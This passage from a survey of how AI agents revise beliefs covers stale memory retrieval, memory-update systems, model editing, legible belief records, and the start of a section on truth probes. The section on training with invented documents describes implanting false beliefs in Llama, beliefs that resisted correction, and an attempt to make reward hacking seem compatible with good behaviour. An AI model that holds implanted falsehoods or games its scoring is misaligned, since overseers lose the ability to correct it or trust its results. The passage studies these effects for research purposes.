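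New notes can also change old ones. In *FadeMem* (2026), a program finds existing notes that resemble the new one, and a language model decides whether each pair is compatible or contradictory, or whether one note includes the other. If they contradict each other, the program weakens the older note, and weakens it more the further apart their dates are, up to a limit.

Suppose the accounts department moves to room 310 and the agent's memory store now holds both the old and new room numbers. The question "Which room is accounts in?" resembles both notes about equally, because an embedding mainly reflects a note's topic and contains little information about whether the note is still true. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks outdated facts first, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts kept for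 testing, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

### Fixed rules for freshness

Using dates to rank notes can put current ones first more often, but it doesn't remove the old ones. When Murshed's program put the newer of the two closest notes first, a current note came first 93% of the time, up from 46%. The top five notes, which are all given to the language model, still included both an old and a current version for 97% of the questions.

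In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outdated note lowers a model's accuracy when the current note is beside it. They gave each model four numbered statements and told it that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when the newest fact appeared with three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The models gave the outdated answer in all 50 errors. However, the new facts were invented and the outdated ones were often true, so a model that names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, when the latest note says Thomas Kyd, may be relying on what it learned in training as much as on the old note.

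It therefore seems safer to remove the old note than to rank it lower. In one of Murshed's comparisons, two systems ranked the same note first for every question, but only one had removed the outdated versions. When the notes had no dates, one language model was 29.5 percentage points more accurate with the list that left out outdated versions, and another was 65.6 points more accurate. The simplest way to remove them is "last write wins", which keeps only the latest value for each fact. On a set of simple factual changes, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for this rule and 58.3% for a store that only adds notes.

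To overwrite a note, the program must recognise that the new one concerns the same fact. Murshed made this harder by shortening names after their first appearance, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". A program that looked for full names then ranked a current note first 16.9% of the time, down from 97.2%. One that merged notes with similar embeddings fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. A program that matched approximate spellings against a list of full names scored 71.4% when it used the matches to file new notes, and 83.1% when it kept every note and used the matches to interpret the question.

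Last write wins also assumes that the newest report is true. This is AGM's Success postulate applied to unfiltered reports, and it has the same weakness. In a test from *MoM* (2026), two reports put one object in different places, with no reason to prefer either. A store that keeps only the last report gives a single answer with no sign of doubt, and that answer is right half the time. The *MoM* system keeps both locations, flags the conflict when queried, and resolves it when a later check arrives. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly after that check. Graphiti, a memory system in practical use, usually chose one location as soon as the second report arrived, and it answered 39.3% correctly after the check.

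A program can resolve such conflicts without a language model. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes one that applies fixed rules, so its decisions are reproducible and people can audit them. It made 67.8% fewer incorrect overwrites than a last-write-wins rule on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but it left more cases undecided.

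### When nobody says that anything has changed

These rules work when a new note states the new value, but people often don't state it. For example, someone tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message is not about cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a cycle commute. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict and build 400 scenarios around it. A language model drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each scenario places the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (pieces of words).

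Chao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of implicit conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For example, someone tells the assistant that Seattle is their home, and in a later conversation they are arranging utilities for a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines a belief about another, as in the example of the broken leg and the cycling. Both kinds call for update rather than revision, because the old belief was true when the assistant stored it.

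Each scenario comes with three questions:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A question with a false premise takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan since the user rides a bike every day.
- A request for advice mentions neither fact, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

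| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-referential: direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Co-referential: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Co-referential: advice | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
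| Propagated: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated: advice | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any existing system, 55.2%. When asked directly, it nearly always noticed that someone had moved house, but it usually went along with a question that assumed they hadn't. Some of the expected answers are debatable. A person with a broken leg may still want to maintain their bike. In another scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot in relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that they have moved, but they could be on holiday. In such cases, a careful reasoner would become less confident in its earlier belief and perhaps ask.

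LightMem often answered requests for advice wrongly even when it had found the new evidence. The 20 notes it retrieved included that evidence in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of its answers in those cases were wrong. Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new evidence. It retrieved three notes for comparison, which included the old note in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing a change. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new notes.

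### Revising at the time of writing, or of answering

Chao and colleagues propose CUPMem as a remedy. When a new conversation arrives, the system extracts possible changes in the user's life and searches for older memories that they might affect. The search covers related areas of life as well as the one that changed, so news of a house move also retrieves memories about commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. Later answers can use only memories still marked as active. If a question presupposes a stale memory, the system rejects that premise and answers from the active ones.

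CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and prompts with false premises. On requests for advice, CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. Its advantage also depends on the set-up. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CUPMem on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, it scored 51.7% on STALE.

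Their own system, StateGraph, scored about the same on STALE (52.0%), but it handles longer chains of consequences. Suppose an assistant believes that its user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. review is feasible, and plans to schedule it. Then the user mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph looks for links between beliefs and tests each one by asking a language model whether the second belief would still hold without the first. It withdraws a belief only if it strictly depended on something now false and has no other support. This is Doyle's truth maintenance with one large difference. Nobody supplies the justifications, so the language model has to reconstruct them from conversations.

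Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested StateGraph and the rebuilt CUPMem on 50 cases they wrote themselves. StateGraph's score for finding the affected beliefs was 82.7% one step away from the change and 75.1% three or more steps away, while CUPMem's score fell from 75.8% to 49.1% over the same distances. StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2% of beliefs, and 19.0% when the researchers removed the test of each link. These results are weak evidence, because only ten cases had the longest chains and the researchers did not record how many times they ran each system. The same language model also both proposes and checks the links, so it can make the same mistake twice.

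Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, intervene after the agent has drafted its answer. Checking the draft's claims catches too little, because a draft can depend on an old belief without stating it. For example, a list of ideas for a weekend in Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts in this way, it found the outdated assumption every time if the question had stated it, but only 38% of the time in open requests for advice. Sun and He's system therefore starts by listing what has changed in the memory, then checks whether the draft fits each change and rewrites it if necessary. Ordinary code checks that the quoted evidence is in the memory and that the new evidence is later than the old.

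With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 39.5% for the same drafts without checks. A version that saw all three questions about a scenario at once reached 87.9%, but the direct question then reveals what has changed, so 73.6% is the fair figure. The checks cost about $0.34 per scenario and led the system to rewrite 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user. A judge found most of these questions unnecessary. A version that repaired only clear errors rewrote 3% of the answers in those cases and still scored 72.3%, so it looks like the better choice for most assistants.

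None of these scores shows that an agent would refrain from acting on an outdated value. *Always-On Agents* (Jung et al., 2026) points out that STALE tests whether an agent knows a stored value is out of date, not whether it refrains from using a tool based on that value.

### Rules that an agent tests for itself

A robot's memory can also include general rules about how its surroundings work, such as "This door opens when I push it." An agent that acts can test such rules. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent that does so while the weights of its language model stay fixed. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and I do A, then Y will happen", and it goes through a cycle:

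1. The agent predicts the result of an action. If the prediction fails, or if it lacks a fact that it needs for a decision, it forms one or more hypotheses.
2. It tests them against later events or in experiments of its own, and it fixes what would count as support or refutation before each experiment begins.
3. A hypothesis may guide decisions only after support from enough separate episodes, objects and tests. The event that suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself.
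4. A counterexample narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent demotes the rule and stops using it, but keeps its evidence in case support returns. It retires a rule that repeated counterexamples have left with no support.

One household task in the ALFWorld simulator was to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent EvoBelief had learned from bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions. An otherwise identical agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened, and never recovered. Over 134 tasks, EvoBelief succeeded 66.4% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 42.5% for the agent without learned rules. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1% and 44.8%.

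The better test of revision is a small grid world in which one key opens a door for 20 episodes and then, without warning, a different key does. On sequences that Wang, Yuan and colleagues held out for testing, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of the episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules. When the old rule failed after the switch, EvoBelief retired it, experimented, and adopted a new one. In a simulated laboratory, it also worked out a hidden numerical law and completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while none of the other agents completed any.

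These simulated worlds are easier for an agent than an office is. Each action has a definite effect, so the agent can count successes and failures, whereas a door that sometimes sticks would require statistics. Experiments in a simulator also do no damage. Wang, Yuan and colleagues suggest limiting risk or requiring human approval for experiments elsewhere.

### Editing the weights directly

The robot's language model may also have outdated or false beliefs in its weights. A developer can retrain the model, which is slow and expensive, or try to edit a single fact directly. Direct editing represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The developer adjusts the weights until the model completes "Beyoncé's latest album is" with the new title, either by training it for a few more steps or by altering the parts of the network associated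 with that fact. The model should then also answer related questions correctly, and its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises twelve objections to treating model editing as rational belief revision. Five concern what the right result of an edit would be. The proper response to evidence depends on background beliefs, and nobody checks the model's before editing it. Learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian or neither. Developers may want to be able to change any belief, but no one can say what else should change if a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese. An edit comes without the source or conversation that a person would use to decide whether to believe a claim. And an agent that uses too much computation to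 keep its beliefs coherent has less left for its task.

Three objections concern testing. A model that learns a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should probably change its credence that the animal is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much. Some test claims, such as that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to be true or false. Most tests also replace a true belief with a false one, although developers mainly need to correct false beliefs, which earlier work by Hase and others found is harder.

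The last four concern whether the model has beliefs that an edit could change. It may imitate many authors who believe different things, in which case it is unclear whose belief the edit changes. It may be more like a database, which its maintainers must keep consistent. Its training never taught it to revise beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few extra steps of word prediction to make it revise them rationally. A model can also express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may not change the other.

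The objections about what the right result of an edit is also apply to memory stores, because someone must still supply the ordering for AGM theory or the prior for Bayes' rule. The objections about whether an edit changes a belief are more damaging to direct editing, and an experiment by Hase and colleagues supports them. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which, for example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They then edited facts and compared the model's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same data. The edits carried over poorly to related facts, and the model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian reasoner's.

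An edit can also change answers it should leave alone. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) taught models a broad arithmetical rule and then an exception for one group of cases. The models often extended the rule to that group before they had seen any examples from it, but when they learned the exception, they also changed answers that should have stayed the same. This happened even though the training repeated the earlier examples. It also happened when the models learned from examples in their context, so the problem is not limited to weight changes.

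### Training on invented documents

If changing one sentence is too narrow, a developer can train the model on many documents that treat a claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where a false claim is true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They compared this method with AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, and with prompting, using the most convincing of 20 instructions that asserted the claim.

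They implanted 24 false claims, usually one per model. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's turning down a move to another league. Others were subtle technical errors, and the most egregious included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the models held the claims:

- For generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
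- For robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- For internal evidence, they used probes, classifiers that read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the claim in related tasks. Prompted models often abandoned it under pressure, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for the most egregious claims. Telling the document-trained models that their training had included a falsehood had only a slight effect. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made little difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B and six claims.

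An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by training a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, including implanted truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims the probe detected, since the invented documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

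Even the successful cases could be inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a broader, less successful attempt, in which the same Llama model was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. This belief was meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned more generally when it learned to exploit such flaws, but the training did not prevent that.

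Slocum and colleagues count an implanted belief as deeper if the model keeps it when another model points out contradictions, and some of their models tried to persuade the other model in return. This persistence is also a drawback for belief revision. If a developer implants a mistake in this way, the people who work with the agent will find it hard to correct.

### Who makes the change, and what record remains

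The methods differ in who decides to change a belief and in what someone could later find out about the change.

| Method | Who decides | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | The developer, through a fixed rule | The newest value only |
| CUPMem | The agent's language model | The old memory, marked as stale |
| StateGraph | The agent's language model, within fixed rules | Old versions, their evidence, and the links along which the change spread |
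| Sun and He's checks | Language models that check each answer, with code to verify their evidence | Dated quotations behind each repair, while the memory itself stays unchanged |
| EvoBelief | The agent, using thresholds set by its developers | The evidence for and against each rule, and the decisions it changed |
| Direct editing and synthetic documents | The developer | New weights, plus whatever records the developer keeps |

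A record helps only if the agent uses it. Murshed found that Graphiti marks outdated facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but that its standard search ignores those marks. A model's weights have no such marks. If an edit to the weights turns out to be wrong, the developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but the agent has no record of the old belief.

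## Can an agent be built to keep its beliefs where people can read them?

A BDI delivery robot keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in separate lists, so an operator can print out all three at any time. But the operator can't tell from the printout why the robot took the lift, because most of the entries had nothing to do with that choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how a program can pick out the relevant entries.

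The program works from a tree with the agent's goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom. Some branches are steps the agent must complete, and others are alternatives, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. In the main example, the agent's goal is to get coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has its own staff card or a colleague's, better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen.

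If someone asks why the agent picked up its own card, the program starts from that action and works up the tree, collecting the goals the action served, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out an alternative, and the agent's preferences among the remaining options. The full answer is that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, some staff card was available, Ann was out, and the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

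People more often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. To answer "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions split and discards the reasons above it, since these apply equally to both. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that the questioner found nothing odd in those. The remaining reasons are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent prefers it. If the questioner names no alternative, the program combines the answers for every action that the agent could have taken instead.

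If someone asked the delivery robot why it took the lift instead of the corridor, it could answer that it believed the corridor door was closed. A person who had just walked through that door would know which belief to correct.

Winikoff tested such explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some got full explanations, some got contrastive ones ("this instead of that") and some got none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the gap for the drone was similar. But contrastive explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

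People preferred the shorter, contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others. In one of those other two, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants may have wanted to know something other than why the robot used a spatula.

More trust is only good if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so the study can't show whether an explanation helps people notice that an agent has acted on a false belief. Noticing this is the main reason to want an explanation from the delivery robot.

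A great strength of a BDI explanation is that it lists the conditions the program checked when it chose the action. A language model has no such tree of conditions, so its developers have to create a record of its beliefs and then make sure its actions depend on that record.

### Probabilities kept by a separate program

One way to make a language model depend on a record is to show it nothing else about the past. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, do this with a separate program that runs the predict-and-correct calculation of a POMDP agent. Each turn has three steps:

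1. The program updates its probabilities. If the new observation was impossible according to its model of the world, it flags this for an operator.
2. It writes out the possible states and their probabilities, along with a fixed description of the available actions and rewards.
3. The language model reads this and names one action. It never sees the earlier actions and observations.

The language model keeps no memory between turns, so earlier events can influence it only through the list of probabilities. An operator who reads the list sees everything the model receives about those events.

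The main test was a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After listening once, the agent would score an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points by opening the door that seems safe, so it should listen again. If the second result agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.97 and the average score rises to about +6.7.

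GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%) when it had the exact probabilities. It did so in 32 (80%) when it had only the latest reading, and in the same number when it kept its own description of its beliefs in words. In both of these versions, it always opened a door after a single reading. However, when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the version with exact probabilities in another experiment, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), so the real advantage may be small. In a second task, breaking into a simulated network of six machines, the scores varied too much to show which version was best.

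There is better evidence that the model uses the probabilities. When Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the correction step, the list always gave each door a probability of 0.5, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes. Corrupting the list changed what the agent did, as we would expect if it acts on the list.

The drawback is that an engineer must list every possible state and supply the probabilities of each change and each observation. Given this information, a conventional planning program could choose the actions without a language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare their agent with two such programs but did not run them.

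If the evidence is a sentence instead of a sensor reading, something also has to turn it into a number. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, leave this to a language model. They simulate discussions among 20 agents about an invented policy question with two opposing answers. Each agent's credence in the first answer is stored outside the language model. When an agent speaks, the model turns its credence into a comment. The model then reads the comment and returns a number e between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports the first answer. Each listener keeps a running total for each answer, α and β, and changes them as follows:

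α ← α₀ + 0.7(α − α₀) + e

β ← β₀ + 0.7(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

The agent's credence is α / (α + β). The factor 0.7 reduces the weight of older comments, and larger starting totals α₀ and β₀ make the credence change less in response to new ones. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 receives a comment rated 0.9. If its totals started at 1 each, its credence rises to 0.63, but if they started at 8 each, it rises only to 0.52.

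Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the language model's translation between numbers and comments remains opaque. When every agent was easily swayed and the average opinion started at 0.50, the group should have settled near 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, but it settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The logs contain both the speaker's stored credence and the number that reached the listeners, so Akbar and colleagues could trace the shift to distortions that were mostly in one direction and accumulated from comment to comment. Without the separate record, the shift would have looked like a genuine change of opinion.

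### Claims with degrees of certainty

Most agents face too many possible situations to list. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead lists short English claims, each marked as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One language model maintains the list and another chooses the actions.

At each step, the first model receives the goal, its previous list and the new observation. It marks claims that the observation confirms as "confirmed" and must immediately replace any that the observation contradicts. The list must cover the agent's location, the known exits, the objects that matter for the goal, what the agent is carrying and its progress so far, but it may not contain plans. In one example, the agent opens a plain door, and its claim about the south exit changes from "possible" to "confirmed", while the location of a cookbook stays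 "unknown". The second model then uses the goal, the new list and the latest observation to choose an action. As in the Belief-State Engine, it has no access to the rest of the history.

Singh and colleagues trained the two models together in text adventure games, rewarding the second for winning. The first also earned rewards for taking in new information, for claims that a judge model marked correct after checking them against the true state of the game, and for using the seven labels evenly. The reward for even use is odd, since an agent that has explored every room should mark most of its claims "confirmed".

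The training games were quests, and the tests added treasure hunts and cooking tasks. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, Agent-BRACE succeeded in 79.3% of the test games on average, compared with 74.0% for the same base model trained to act directly on its full history. Agent-BRACE did worse on cooking, at 69.0% against 75.5%. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, it did better on all three kinds of game, and its average lead was wider, with 72.8% against 58.3%.

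The degrees of certainty seem to matter. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the Qwen3-4B average fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. But a more accurate list did not always help. Removing the rewards for correct claims and for taking in new information lowered the average to 75.3% but raised success on cooking to 82.0%.

A person reading the list can rely on its strongest labels. The judge model rated at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims as true. It rated 68% of "unknown" claims as true early in a game and 54% later. Singh and colleagues call this underconfidence because they treat "unknown" as a probability of about zero, but their own instructions define it as having no evidence, and under that definition a figure near one half is about right. By their scoring, the labels' average squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.28 over the course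 of a game. That is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, although *Agent-BRACE* describes it as better than chance.

Because the first model earns part of its reward when the second succeeds, training them together could also lead them to use a word like "doubtful" in a way that helps the second model but misleads a human reader. The judge's checks discourage this. A direct test would be to change a label by hand and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the word suggests.

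### A forecast with its evidence

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about future events. The agent keeps a record of its probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, it rewrites the record and then either searches the web, reads a page, looks up data or submits its forecast.

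One question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at a probability of 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 when it learned of the president's executive order and found that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through seven more search steps. At the last step it submitted 0.28, reasoning that the site used fixed map images, which can take years to replace. The name did not appear in time.

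The record makes this easy to follow, but it was also late. The final drop came from no new search result. The agent had already come across signs that the maps were fixed images, and it combined them only as it submitted its answer. Anyone watching the record would have seen 0.65 until the very end. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it actually computes is a separate problem.)

Murphy compared agents with and without the record on 400 past questions. A perfect score was 100, and always forecasting 0.5 would earn 50. The record raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the score fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

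In the standard version, the agent sees its whole history as well as the record, so it could ignore the record. Murphy therefore tried a version that sees only the latest record and the latest step. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the restricted version scored 75.1 and the full-history version scored 72.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The record evidently holds most of what the agent needs, but this doesn't prove that an agent with access to both relies on the record.

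Murphy also tested whether a formal calculation would do better than letting the model choose the probability. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer turned out to be yes (r₁) and if it turned out to be no (r₀). The calculation was

new log odds = old log odds + α × log [(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

where α, usually below 1, allows for search results that repeat each other. With ratings of 8 and 3 and an α of 0.35, a credence of 0.50 rises to 0.58. The best version scored 65.7 on 80 questions, against 70.4 for the model's own judgement of the same evidence, even though Murphy chose α to suit those questions. Bayes' rule worked for the tiger because the exact probabilities were available. Here they were guesses, and the arithmetic could not make up for that.

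### Does the agent act on the record or merely keep it?

An agent that sees both its history and a record of its beliefs may draw on either. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, logged enough data to compare the two in the game Werewolf. Nine players have secret roles. Three are werewolves, who kill a player each night, and the others try to identify them and vote them out by day.

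A separate program stores each player's suspicions as probabilities. After a claim, a vote or a death, it changes the log odds of a role by the product of three numbers, which represent the weight of that kind of event, whether the event points towards or away from the role, and how credible its source is. The program then adds the player's top suspects to the language model's instructions, with a warning that these suspicions may be wrong. The suspicions are therefore the program's calculations, not statements by the model. The table shows how often the good side won and how often players aimed an action at their top suspect.

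| Who received suspicions | Games | Good side won | Action matched top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |

When everyone received suspicions, the good side won almost twice as often, yet only about one action in five (20.7%) matched the top suspect. That figure includes the werewolves, who know their partners, so their "top suspect" is usually someone they have good reason to protect. For the good side, 37.0% is probably the fairer figure. Counting only exact matches is also strict, since a player might use the list to narrow down the suspects or to speak more cautiously. The witch, a good player who can poison one person, wrongly poisoned good players 22 times in 200 games without suspicions and four times with them.

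In the last two rows, the suspicions helped the good side more when only the werewolves had them than when only the good side did. We would expect the opposite if they helped players find werewolves, so Gao and colleagues don't attribute the extra wins to the content of the suspicions. This caution seems right, since the extra text might have changed how the agents talked and voted.

Telling players more firmly to follow the list hardly worked. Matches rose from 25.0% to 28.0%, and the good side's wins fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, which is within the margin of error for 80 games each. The suspicions were often nearly equal, so a player had little reason to prefer the first name to the second.

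A better test would keep the format of the list but shuffle the names. If the good side still won as often, the list's content would not have mattered. None of the experiment's eight conditions included this test. The Belief-State Engine passed a test of this kind when its agent kept listening after being given false 50–50 odds. When an agent sees its full history as well as the record of its beliefs, only a test like this can show that it acts on the beliefs people read there.

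### What unreadable beliefs gain

Writing beliefs in words takes time, and each rewriting can lose information. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores them instead as lists of numbers that no person can read. One list holds what the agent has learned so far, for example that a laptop is not on the dresser. Several others hold rival guesses about what it has not yet learned, such as that the laptop is on the bed or in a drawer. After each action, LAMB compares the result with each guess's prediction, revises the guesses accordingly and weighs them again. The language model receives all this as 12 lists of numbers placed before its instructions.

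The table compares LAMB with two methods that keep beliefs in words and with a stronger model that reads its full history. The first two columns give the percentage of tasks completed, and the last two give the average progress on each task.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU (text summary) | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
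| Agent-BRACE | 30.5 | 28.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

LAMB was also faster than PABU, taking 18.5 seconds per ALFWorld task against 42.0, mainly because it doesn't write its beliefs out. These gains are large enough to justify choosing LAMB for an agent that plays games, but the two systems differ in more than the format of their beliefs. LAMB learned from labels that gave the true state of the simulated world, for example, so its lead over PABU may not come only from storing beliefs as numbers. Gemini 3 Flash beat LAMB on ALFWorld using only a plain transcript, which suggests that a strong enough model can do without unreadable memory on some tasks. A transcript is readable, but it shows only what the agent saw and did, and the agent's conclusions stay inside the network.

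A technician who knows that the corridor door is open can't simply delete LAMB's belief that it is closed, because LAMB holds its beliefs as numbers and not as written statements. The technician can tell the robot and hope that the numbers change in the right way. Training taught LAMB to predict facts about the simulated world from these numbers, so an operator could perhaps partly solve the problem by reading those predictions, but would still need to check them against what the robot does. For a robot that works among people, beliefs that someone can correct seem worth some lost speed and a few failed deliveries.

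### What to show to whom

A technician, a passer-by and an accident investigator need different information from the same robot. IEEE 7001, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore sets separate requirements for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. For each group, it defines transparency levels from 0 (none) to 5.

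For users, the first level requires documentation of how the system generally works, and the second requires interactive training material. At the third level, users can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At the fourth, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The fifth requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

A BDI agent can meet the third level with the kind of answer that Winikoff generates, and a short answer is probably best, given how full explanations lowered confidence in that study. An investigator would want the opposite: every stored probability or claim, with its time and the observation that changed it. The Belief-State Engine logs the probabilities before and after each observation, which suits that purpose well. (Legal duties to keep such logs are a separate matter.)

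The standard also defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of what a system did, in a form its audience can understand. A list of suspicions that the players in a Werewolf game ignored would not meet that definition, even if it were easy to read.

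## Can beliefs be read from a neural network's activations?

If the delivery robot's belief about the corridor door exists only as activations, a technician inspecting it will find thousands of unlabelled numbers. A probe, like those Slocum and colleagues used to check implanted claims, turns these numbers into a score for how strongly the model represents "The corridor door is open" as true. But a probe will produce a score for any sentence, even if the score doesn't measure what the probe's builders intended.

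### How to build a truth probe

The usual method goes like this:

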